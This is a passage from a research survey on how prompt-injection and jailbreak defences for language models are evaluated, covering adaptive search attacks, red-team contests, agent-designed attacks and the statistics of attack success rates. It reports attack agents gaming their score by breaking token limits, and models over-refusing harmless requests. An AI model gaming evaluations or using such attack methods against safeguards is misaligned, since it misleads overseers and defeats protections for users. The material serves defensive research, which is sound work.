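| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static template. The 1 per cent success rate quoted above appears to come from adding Spotlighting to the MetaSecAlign model, on which the template succeeded only 5 per cent of the time even without Spotlighting.

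The search did less well against GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates there too, which is plausible but untested. Spotlighting, which only changes the prompt, cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 per cent, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance with 80 scenarios. This contradicts their claim that such defences offer no improvement over an undefended model, although the claim holds for Gemini. Spotlighting is still not robust, since it failed nearly half the time.

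Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences. They tested each defence the way its original paper did, so the tests differed, and they chose for each defence the attack they thought most likely to work. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan.

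The study therefore provides little evidence about defences that restrict what an assistant can do, whatever the model has been persuaded of. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking these defences and describes their resistance to a strong adaptive attack as still unknown. A simpler case provides some encouraging evidence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations over hundreds of rounds. The attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

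### The contest

Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks through an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of the 40 challenges combined an AgentDojo task with a model and sometimes a defence. Contestants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but they saw only a pseudonym for the model and did not know whether a defence was active. They beat every challenge. Their successful injections included 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

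The search attack had also run on 29 of the scenarios. It succeeded on 69 per cent of them within 800 queries, while at least one contestant succeeded on every one. This compares a single search with a crowd, however. The best contestant who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded on 75 per cent, and the search beat the other two who tried them all. One search was therefore roughly as good as one determined contestant. If three attackers each broke 69 per cent of scenarios and their failures were independent, together they would break

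$$1 - (1 - 0.69)^3 \approx 0.97$$

of them. Real failures overlap, but several searches from different starting points would probably have closed part of the gap. Nasr and colleagues expect so too, because results varied a lot from one run to the next.

### Is such an attacker realistic?

One objection to adaptive testing is that few real attackers read the method section of a defence paper and then spend hundreds of queries on one target. If most attackers paste in something they found online, a filter that stops those attempts is useful even if a research team can beat it. Nasr and colleagues also call filters a useful but limited component of a broader defence.

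The argument for adapting the attack to the defence comes from computer security, which follows a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: assume that the enemy knows how the system works. Designs leak, and many are public from the start. A defence that depends on secrecy may stop working the day someone describes it, and the defender has no way to know when that has happened. Evaluators should also assume that attackers can put in a lot of effort, since computing gets cheaper and a single attacker can share a working prompt with everyone else.

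The results also weaken the objection, because breaking most of these defences did not require an unlimited attacker. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. MELON failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and the contestants knew nothing about any of the defences.

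The attackers did need to try inputs on the target and see the results. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found this to be a real barrier. Injections optimised on small open models did not work on GPT-5. Even with direct access, the paper's adapted version of TAP succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time against GPT-5, compared with 45.2 per cent against a small open model. Not knowing the user's exact task was much less of an obstacle, since injections optimised over many tasks did at least as well as those written for one. An attacker who plants an instruction in a stranger's email usually can't watch the recipient's assistant, but may be able to practise on their own account.

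A developer who claims only that a defence increases the resources an attack needs does not have to assume the strongest attacker, but should report how the attack's success rate grows with those resources. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the attacker's best case "one valid threat model", but in its experiments even the most successful version of an attack failed on some harmful requests where weaker versions of the same attack succeeded.

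### Adaptive tests by the defenders

Several defence papers from 2026 describe an attack as adaptive, which can mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, learns from its answers, or both. *MINE* (2026), for example, tests a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents. An attacker with full knowledge of the filter plants a pair of passages designed to evade it, and succeeds 4.76 per cent of the time on one set of documents and 23.20 per cent on another. The attacker fixes the design in advance, so it cannot correct a bad guess.

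*The Model Knows Better* (2026) studies medical systems made up of several AI agents, and separately tests attackers who know the defence and attackers who get feedback from the system. Three attacks designed with the defence in mind reached their target in 3 to 14 per cent of cases. An attacker who knew nothing about the defence, but could revise its attempts after seeing the system's final answers, succeeded in 27 to 35 per cent. The second attacker was also stronger without the defence (54 to 84 per cent, against 19 to 52), so the defence reduced both success rates, but the first test alone would make it look much more effective. An attacker with both knowledge and feedback would presumably succeed more often.

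A defender's adaptive attack can also be too weak. JBShield detects jailbreaks by looking for two concepts, "toxic" and "jailbreak", in the model's internal activity. Its inventors reported a success rate of zero for a version of GCG adapted to it, but published no code and did not describe in detail what the attack optimised. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) confirms that standard GCG does not get past the detector, but presents an attack that does, by lowering the model's tendency to refuse and both of the detector's scores at the same time.

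*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack success rate of 1.9 per cent for its model on AgentDojo's static attacks, and also tests the model with an adaptive form of GCG. GCG is a doubtful choice, since Hofer and colleagues found it much weaker than search (24.1 per cent against 45.2 on the same small model). Chen and colleagues describe their work as an initial step and don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

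He, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-tested seven older defences in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* before proposing their own. On one small model, the best static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8 per cent of the time. The true gap may be smaller, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable.

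Their own defence, RETA, trains the model to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10 per cent of the time. Adaptive attacks are a much better test than static ones, but these may not have been very strong. They succeeded at most 50 per cent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, three defences that the search by Nasr and colleagues usually broke, although on different models.

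### Letting the attacker react

The replayed attacks described earlier come from a larger benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that measures what an attacker gains by reacting. Jain and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios, such as a reviewer deciding whether to accept a paper or a coding assistant holding another user's password. One language model attacks and another defends. The attacker sees each answer and can try again, for up to 15 rounds, while the defender starts every round with no memory of the last. Three models played both roles in 945 contests:

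| Defender | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

An attacker with fifteen attempts could succeed more often than one with a single attempt, even if it learned nothing from its failures. To separate the effect of repetition from that of learning, Jain and colleagues tested an attacker in three scenarios where it could not see its earlier attempts or the answers to them. It failed in all 36 contests, while an attacker that could see this history won 13 of 36 with the same number of attempts.

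The size of the rise is harder to generalise. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which makes a large difference between the first and fifteenth rounds more likely. The defender also had no memory of earlier rounds, which helped the attacker. In another experiment, a defender with that memory lost 31 per cent of contests instead of 57 per cent. But the attacker's success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would have given higher figures.

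Google's researchers got a different result for jailbreaks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an attacker model in their first experiments did no better over ten adaptive turns than it would have done by repeating its first turn ten times. They calculated the second figure from 20 separate attempts at each request. If $M$ of the 20 first turns succeed, the chance of at least one success in ten independent repeats is

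$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{20}\right)^{10}.$$

A single turn succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in that work. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89 per cent of the time, so adaptation could add little. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, only 3 of 945 first rounds succeeded. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, but the adaptive attackers succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time overall. Adapting to the model's answers probably matters most against defences that hardly ever fail on the first attempt, which are the ones that look best in a static test.

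### Stronger attackers against the same model

Models have become harder to attack since 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave a new attacker 25 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and it succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6. In the earlier experiments on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded in half of the scenarios within 13 queries. The comparison is rough, because the attackers differed and the newer model had Google's external defences. Attacks from a large public contest also succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, but those attacks are stored, so they have the weaknesses of any static test set.

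Kurakin and colleagues then built 100 scenarios of their own, turned off the external defences and let 16 agents work on each scenario, sharing notes and promising attempts. The injected instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model could not resist merely by recognising something dangerous. The table shows how often the agents succeeded within 150 queries, depending on which model ran them:

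| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

All four attackers were adaptive and had the same tools and budget, but testing Gemini 4 Argon with only the three weaker ones would have given a success rate of zero. When Argon attacked itself, raising the limit from 150 to 320 queries increased the success rate from 13 to 34 per cent.

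## Can one standard attack serve as a yardstick?

If changing the attacker can move a model's figure from 0 to 13 per cent, two robustness figures are comparable only when the same attack produced both. Image researchers had a standard attack in AutoAttack, the fixed package behind the RobustBench leaderboard, but language-model researchers have nothing comparable. AutoAttack was hard to improve on for the models that the leaderboard accepted. For the three highest-ranked models in the paper by Croce and colleagues, the best attack anyone had run lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

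### Why text is harder to standardise

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, which works because an attacker can change a pixel's colour slightly in whatever direction the gradient indicates. Someone attacking a language model has to replace whole tokens, so gradients help much less.

Filters add to the problem because many deployed models sit behind a separate classifier that inspects the request or the answer and returns only a verdict. Even an attacker with the model's weights then has no gradient through the whole system. Croce and colleagues excluded image classifiers with similar problems from RobustBench. Under the same rule, a jailbreak leaderboard would have to exclude many of the systems people use, because they have filters and sample their answers at random.

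Image researchers also had an agreed limit on changes to a picture, which settled what counted as success. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the attacker's task as a search over token sequences of any length. It also notes that researchers have no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, so someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful.

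Even on images, the standard attack, AutoAttack, was reliable only for a narrow class of defences. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* found that other existing attacks did better once the classifier had a simple defence.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

In early 2024, two groups tried to make jailbreak results comparable by standardising everything in the test except the attack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that earlier papers had used at least nine different test set-ups. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, changed the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30 per cent. They fixed it at 512 tokens, trained a judge, and wrote 510 harmful requests, reserving 410 for final testing so that people would not tune their methods on them. They then ran 18 attacks against 33 models. No model resisted every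 attack, and every attack did badly on at least one model.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless requests reveal models that score well by refusing too much. Llama 2, for example, refused more than 60 per cent of them. JailbreakBench also fixes the system prompts, chat format and judge, and publishes the jailbreak prompts so that others can check the results.

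Chao and colleagues chose not to standardise the attacks because they expected the right attack to differ from one defence to the next. Their results for the small Llama 2 model show how much the measured success rate can depend on the attack. With the same model, requests and judge, the success rate was 0 per cent for both PAIR and a popular role-play template, and 3 per cent for GCG. It was 90 per cent for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which combines a hand-written prompt with random search.

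The first tests of defences on JailbreakBench were weaker still, since they only replayed prompts that had worked on the undefended model. GCG's success rate against Vicuna fell from 80 to 3 per cent when a filter rejected improbable-looking text. With the same filter, prompts from the random-search attack still worked 88 per cent of the time, so GCG's low score mostly reflects how odd its strings look. Chao and colleagues called this replay test possibly the simplest type of evaluation and expected more sophisticated attacks to do better.

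Both benchmarks made it easier to compare attacks, but a developer could still choose a weak attack and report a low ASR under the standard rules. Two years later, *SoK* still described jailbreak evaluation as fragmented and too dependent on ASR.

### Six properties of a standard attack

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, propose an attack called IHO as a step towards the missing standard. They judge attacks by six properties:

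- **Access:** the attack should need only black-box access, because the companies behind the most capable models seldom release the weights.
- **Transfer:** it should work on models and requests that it has not met before, so that evaluators don't have to start again each time.
- **Adjustment to the target:** it should use the target's answers to change its own approach.
- **Ease of use:** it should not need hand-written prompts or elaborate engineering for each target, and it should send few queries, since a provider may notice and block a flood of them.
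- **Efficiency:** the total cost should be low, including any training, sampling and judging.
- **Harmfulness:** it should keep finding more harmful answers as the evaluator spends more effort, and those answers should be seriously harmful rather than just past the point of refusal.

Adjustment and harmfulness matter most when interpreting a failed attack. An attack that ignores the target's answers, or stops improving after a few hundred queries, can easily miss a weakness. The other properties mainly determine how many people can run the attack and on which systems. They can also make the attack weaker, because it then uses neither the model's weights nor human design, both of which have helped to break defences.

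The list of six properties doesn't include a test of whether the attack finds known jailbreaks, so an attack could have all six without anyone knowing what share of existing jailbreaks it finds.

### The same model under different attacks

IHO is a language model that writes jailbreak prompts. Its developers repeatedly trained it to prefer prompts whose answers a judge had scored as more harmful.

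Limbach and colleagues compared it with six existing attacks on 60 requests from JailbreakBench. Each attack could draw 512 answers per request from the target, and it succeeded on a request if the judge, StrongREJECT, gave at least one answer more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran PAIR with its usual smaller budget as well. The table shows the share of requests on which GCG, the best of the existing attacks and IHO succeeded:

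| Target | GCG | Best existing attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 68% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 53% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% |
| Circuit Breakers with a filter | cannot run | 13% | 35% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

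On the three undefended models, IHO was about as good as the best existing attack. The choice of attack mattered much more on the defended models. Someone who tested Circuit Breakers only with GCG would have called it immune, but IHO jailbroke it on more than half of the requests.

The choice of attack also affects which defence looks better. Circuit Breakers looks more robust than latent adversarial training under GCG (attack success rates of 0 and 10 per cent, respectively). It looks slightly less robust under IHO (62 and 55 per cent), and much less robust on 40 further requests that IHO had not trained on (72 and 45 per cent). Using one standard attack would make such comparisons consistent, but the ranking might reverse if a different attack were chosen as the standard.

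The budget of 512 answers excludes those IHO used in training. According to its published settings, it drew an average of 256 answers per request from the target model in each of six training rounds. This training probably doesn't explain its lead, because it also did well on the 40 new requests. But unlike most of the other attacks, it had been trained on the same model it was tested against.

The figures also depend on the judge's threshold. When Limbach and colleagues counted any answer scoring above 0.5 as a success, IHO's success rate on Circuit Breakers rose from 62 to 100 per cent. GCG's rose only to 7 per cent, so a strict threshold was not the main reason GCG failed.

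The researchers also attacked a commercial system, the reasoning model GLM-5.3-Flash, whose provider runs an undisclosed filter. With 128 attempts per request, the better of two existing attacks succeeded on 27.5 per cent of requests. IHO succeeded on 85 per cent when trained on GLM itself and on 92.5 per cent when trained on the larger Qwen model. The researchers had planned to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had a research grant for such work. They didn't test Anthropic's models for similar reasons. Outsiders can't use an attack as a common yardstick if providers ban them for running it.

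### The human check

Since IHO learns from a judge, its success rate could rise because it finds answers the judge wrongly scores as harmful. To check, one of the researchers labelled answers that StrongREJECT had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defence had produced them.

The largest error they report concerned Inpainting, the untrained attack on which they had built IHO. Against Circuit Breakers, the automated judge counted a success on 36.7 per cent of requests, about three times the 11.7 per cent given by human labels. The comparison rests on one person's labels for 65 answers.

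For attacks with more judged successes, they labelled a sample of up to 100 answers and estimated the rest. If a share $p$ of the answers that the judge counts as harmful really are harmful, and a request has $K$ such answers, the estimated chance that at least one is real is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

IHO remained well ahead of Inpainting after this correction. But the formula treats the judge's errors as independent, and Limbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may be correlated. Suppose one in five judged successes is real and a request has ten judged successes. The formula then gives an 89 per cent chance of at least one real jailbreak. If the judge made the same mistake about all ten answers, the chance would be closer to 20 per cent. An attack trained to get high scores will tend to produce many judged successes per request, so the correction may leave IHO's score too high.

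### Weaknesses of a fixed standard

Once everyone uses the same attack, developers will build defences that stop it. In HarmBench, for example, Mazeika and colleagues trained their own model, R2D2, against GCG, which then succeeded only 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent against the small Llama 2 model. R2D2's advantage was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and Andriushchenko and colleagues later jailbroke it on every request they tried. If GCG had been the standard attack, R2D2 would have looked like the most robust model available.

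IHO is harder to prepare for than a list of prompts because an evaluator can retrain it on each new defence. Evaluators will often need to do this, since versions trained on weakly defended models did badly against strong defences. But a standard that involves retraining is a procedure rather than a fixed attack, so two laboratories that follow it may produce attackers of different strength. A defender can also run the procedure in advance and train against the resulting attacker.

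The attack may also learn the judge's mistakes. Limbach and colleagues checked for this by scoring answers to the 40 new requests with HarmBench's judge, which had played no part in training. IHO's lead over Inpainting changed as follows:

| Target | Lead by StrongREJECT | Lead by HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 47 points | 10 points |
| Circuit Breakers with a filter | 37 points | 5 points |
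| Latent adversarial training | 22 points | 20 points |
| Continuous adversarial training | 30 points | 25 points |

They correctly conclude that the improvements persist on most targets, but on Circuit Breakers most of IHO's lead over Inpainting disappeared. Inpainting's success rate there was 25 per cent with StrongREJECT and 50 per cent with HarmBench's judge, while IHO's fell from 72 to 60. IHO's advantage on that defence is therefore much less certain than it appeared with StrongREJECT alone.

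The most basic limitation of a fixed attack is that nobody has adapted it to the defence. Limbach and colleagues recognise this and call IHO "adapting" rather than adaptive, because it learns from the target's answers but uses no information about how the defence works. Such information can matter a great deal, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON. Their reinforcement-learning attack also broke Circuit Breakers on every request, although the requests differed from those in the IHO comparison. IHO's 62 per cent success rate against Circuit Breakers is not evidence that the defence is robust on the other 38 per cent of requests.

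Combining several attacks would help with some of this, as it did in AutoAttack. In the IHO comparison, repeated sampling did as well as IHO on undefended Llama 3 but never succeeded against either kind of adversarial training. The best existing attack also changed from one target to another. Jain and colleagues found that three attacker models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone. The three models together also used three times as many contests, so some of the gain came from extra attempts.

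Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and a jailbreak standard would be useful in the same role. If the standard attack breaks a defence, nobody needs to design an attack specific to it. If the standard attack fails, the low ASR allows a fair comparison with other defences under that attack, but the developer still needs someone who knows the defence's design to attack it.

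### AI agents that design attacks

Adapting attacks by hand is slow, and the results depend on who does it. Several groups have therefore tried to have AI agents do the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, asked agents to break 75 defences for image classifiers. They counted a defence as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half of the original figure. Of the 75 implementations, 24 came from a self-study course with clean, simple code, and 51 were research code:

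| Agent's model | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

Attacking a defence cost between about 50 cents and four dollars, far less than an expert's time. The agents' models date from early 2025 or before, so current agents would probably break many more defences. The agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got 20 of the 51 research defences running in the form it needed, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a software library. An agent that cannot run a defence has not tested it, so these failures are not evidence of robustness.

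Carlini and colleagues suggested jailbreak defences as a next step. *Claudini* (2026) followed this suggestion, using agents that write new attack programs rather than individual prompts. The agents started with more than 30 existing attacks and improved on them by trial and error. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing attack got harmful requests past it 47.5 per cent of the time, while the best programs from two separate agent runs succeeded 75 and 80 per cent of the time. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best agent-written attacks succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing attack after automatic tuning.

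Before using their attacks on Meta-SecAlign, the agents had developed them on other models, with a task that resembles a test on known solutions. An attack controlled 15 input tokens and had to make the model output 10 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers considered this achievable because the input has room for the target and an instruction to repeat it. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target text. This shortcut gave excellent scores by exploiting a quirk of the task that real defences don't share, and the resulting attack did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned existing attack.

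Another agent stopped finding real improvements and started gaming the score, for instance by using more tokens than the rules allowed. The researchers could tell because its attacks did no better on requests it had not seen. Anyone who lets agents design attacks will need similar checks.

*Claudini* argues that any new defence should at least survive attacks designed by agents. This is reasonable for defences whose weights the evaluator can obtain, since the agents' attacks all need white-box access. Those attacks mostly recombined existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. An unusual defence might therefore survive because nobody has yet published the idea needed to break it.

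*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates black-box attacks for prompt injection. A language model rewrites an injection a few times, using only the success rate of each version and no information about which defence is active. Each injection has to work for several different user requests. Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, which restricts the actions an assistant may take. Against the filter PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0 to 28 per cent.

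The 28 per cent is well below the 49 and 71 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard on two other models, with up to 800 queries per search. The models and tasks differ, but an automatic attack that uses little compute probably misses much of a defence's weakness.

A ready-made attack can also become less effective when the target changes. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence of the same name, tried AutoDojo on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that it succeeded little more often than the original fixed attacks. The paper left this result out of its main adaptive tests because such a weak attack would reveal little about the defence, and noted that a proper test would need other strategies. Reporting the low ASR would have made the defence look better tested than it was, but without a stronger attack, its robustness in that setting remained unknown.

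## What quantity does an attack success rate estimate?

Comparing the attack success rates (ASRs) of two models makes sense only if both rates measure the same well-defined quantity. Some researchers doubt that jailbreak research has such a quantity to measure.

### The doubt

Rando, Zhang and colleagues raise this doubt in a 2025 workshop paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and in a longer version, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026). They start from the premise that research on image classifiers progressed slowly even though its problem was well defined.

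Jailbreak research has no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, so in practice "harmful" means whatever that model flags. Human judges are not always better, since someone without expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Jailbreaks also have no natural limit on the input, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the attacker wrote. This means that trivial attacks can count, such as pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but gives the user nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

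Some researchers think jailbreaks are a simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others, whereas a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never do.

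The doubt is weaker for prompt injection because, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, an evaluator can often check directly whether an assistant sent an email it should not have sent. For jailbreaks, they show that an ASR means little until someone has specified what counts as harm and what the attacker may do, but it doesn't follow that nobody can specify these things.

### Simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) propose measuring something easier in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They argue that current benchmarks conflate what a developer trained the model to refuse with how well those refusals withstand attack. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to withhold, so a model may "fail" on these requests without any attack.

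They propose narrower tests, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur. A simple program can detect slurs, so the test needs no judge. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. A successful attack then certainly exists, as in the trigger contests, and the evaluator can see at once whether the model has revealed the key. Companies could supply such models, built to imitate their real safeguards.

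Schwinn and colleagues discuss the objection that real systems may stay vulnerable even as people make progress on the simple task. Real attackers also have to get past filters and account monitoring. And automated searches on simplified tasks missed some important kinds of weakness. For instance, researchers found by hand that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models.

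A definition of harm can be precise but useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting an answer as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Slurs are a much less arbitrary choice, but a model's resistance to producing them is still weak evidence that it will refuse to explain how to make a weapon. Simple objectives therefore work well for comparing search algorithms, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

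### Estimates and estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues keep the original question but require evaluators to state it explicitly. They compare an ASR to the result of a medical trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one. Doctors use these results mainly to judge how future patients would do. The survival rate among future patients is the estimand, the true quantity of interest, and the trial's figure is an estimate of it.

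To give an ASR an estimand, the evaluator has to specify three things:

- the success criterion $h$, which determines which answers fulfil a harmful goal;
- a distribution $D$ of harmful goals, which determines what attackers ask for and how often;
- the conditions $C$, which cover the attacker's access, knowledge and resources, and the settings of the model.

The estimand is then the probability that the attack succeeds on a goal drawn at random:

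$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim D}\left[\text{the attack, under conditions } C, \text{ fulfils } g \text{ according to } h\right].$$

This $\alpha$ describes one attack, so even a perfect estimate of it would miss the weaknesses that the attack cannot find.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands must be comparable. If one treatment's two-year survival rate is higher than another's three-year rate, for example, that does not show that the first treatment is better. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must be a good estimate of its own estimand. This requires a list of goals that represents $D$ and a judge whose decisions match $h$, since judge errors can shift the rate in either direction.

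The requests used to test an attack may not be ones the model should refuse. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests that were meant to violate providers' policies, and reported success rates above 80 per cent for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write a speech. A model that answers such questions has not necessarily been jailbroken, so the high rate is poor evidence of vulnerability.

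The goals also limit comparisons between kinds of harm. A higher ASR for hate speech than for crime may only mean that the hate speech requests were easier to get answered. If evaluators drew both sets of requests from what real users ask, the comparison would be fair and would show which kind of harm the model produces more often in use.

### What repetition does to the rate

The number of attempts is part of the estimand, and studies often leave it out. Suppose that each answer to a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that $K$ answers are all harmless is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

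$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers | 392 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings. For each request, they drew 8 answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, used a scoring model to pick the one that looked most harmful, and passed it to the judge. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the attack reached an ASR of 0.89. GCG reached 0.31, but they had judged it on one answer per request, produced with the last suffix GCG found. They concluded that their method was more effective.

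Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two figures estimate different quantities, since the first is a best-of-392 rate and the second is a one-shot rate. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, for example by trying 392 of the 500 suffixes from its search.

Nobody can convert one rate into the other afterwards, because requests differ in how likely they are to succeed. If $p_g$ is the chance per answer for goal $g$, the one-shot and best-of-$K$ rates are

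$$\alpha_1 = \mathbb{E}[p_g], \qquad \alpha_K = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1-p_g)^K\right].$$

The first rate only confines the second to a range:

$$\alpha_1 \le \alpha_K \le 1 - (1-\alpha_1)^K.$$

The lower limit applies when every goal succeeds either always or never, so repetition changes nothing. The upper limit applies when all goals have the same chance of success. With a one-shot rate of 0.31, repeating GCG's final prompt 392 times could give a success rate anywhere from 0.31 to almost 1.

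An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows this happening in real models. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of Huang's settings. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all of them, but the best-of-49 rate rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. At higher temperatures, some requests that had practically no chance of success gained a small chance, while many others became less likely to succeed. The average hardly changed, but the small chances added up over 49 attempts. The unusual settings mostly had not made single answers more harmful, although Huang and colleagues had believed they did.

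### Attacks compared with asking again

If repetition alone can raise the success rate so much, an attack that uses many attempts should have to do better than plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from the study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one unaltered 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at a temperature of 2.0. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The 17 jailbreak methods had used about 50 attempts each on that model, and the best had scored 88 per cent, while most had scored below 60 per cent. The judges were similar but not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

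The 83 per cent probably overstates how often plain repetition obtains real help with something harmful. Many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and very high temperatures tend to produce nonsense that a judge may mistake for compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on the same model, with 50 harmful requests and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, the judge that looked most closely at the content counted successes on 50 per cent of requests, and an informal check by hand suggested about 42 per cent.

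On a newer model, an attack succeeded more often than repeating plain requests did. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and obtained a harmful answer to 46 per cent of them within 50 attempts and 65 per cent within 1,000. A variant of the GCG attack reached 84 per cent with 50 answers per request. Plain repetition was less successful at temperatures well above 1.0 because the answers became incoherent.

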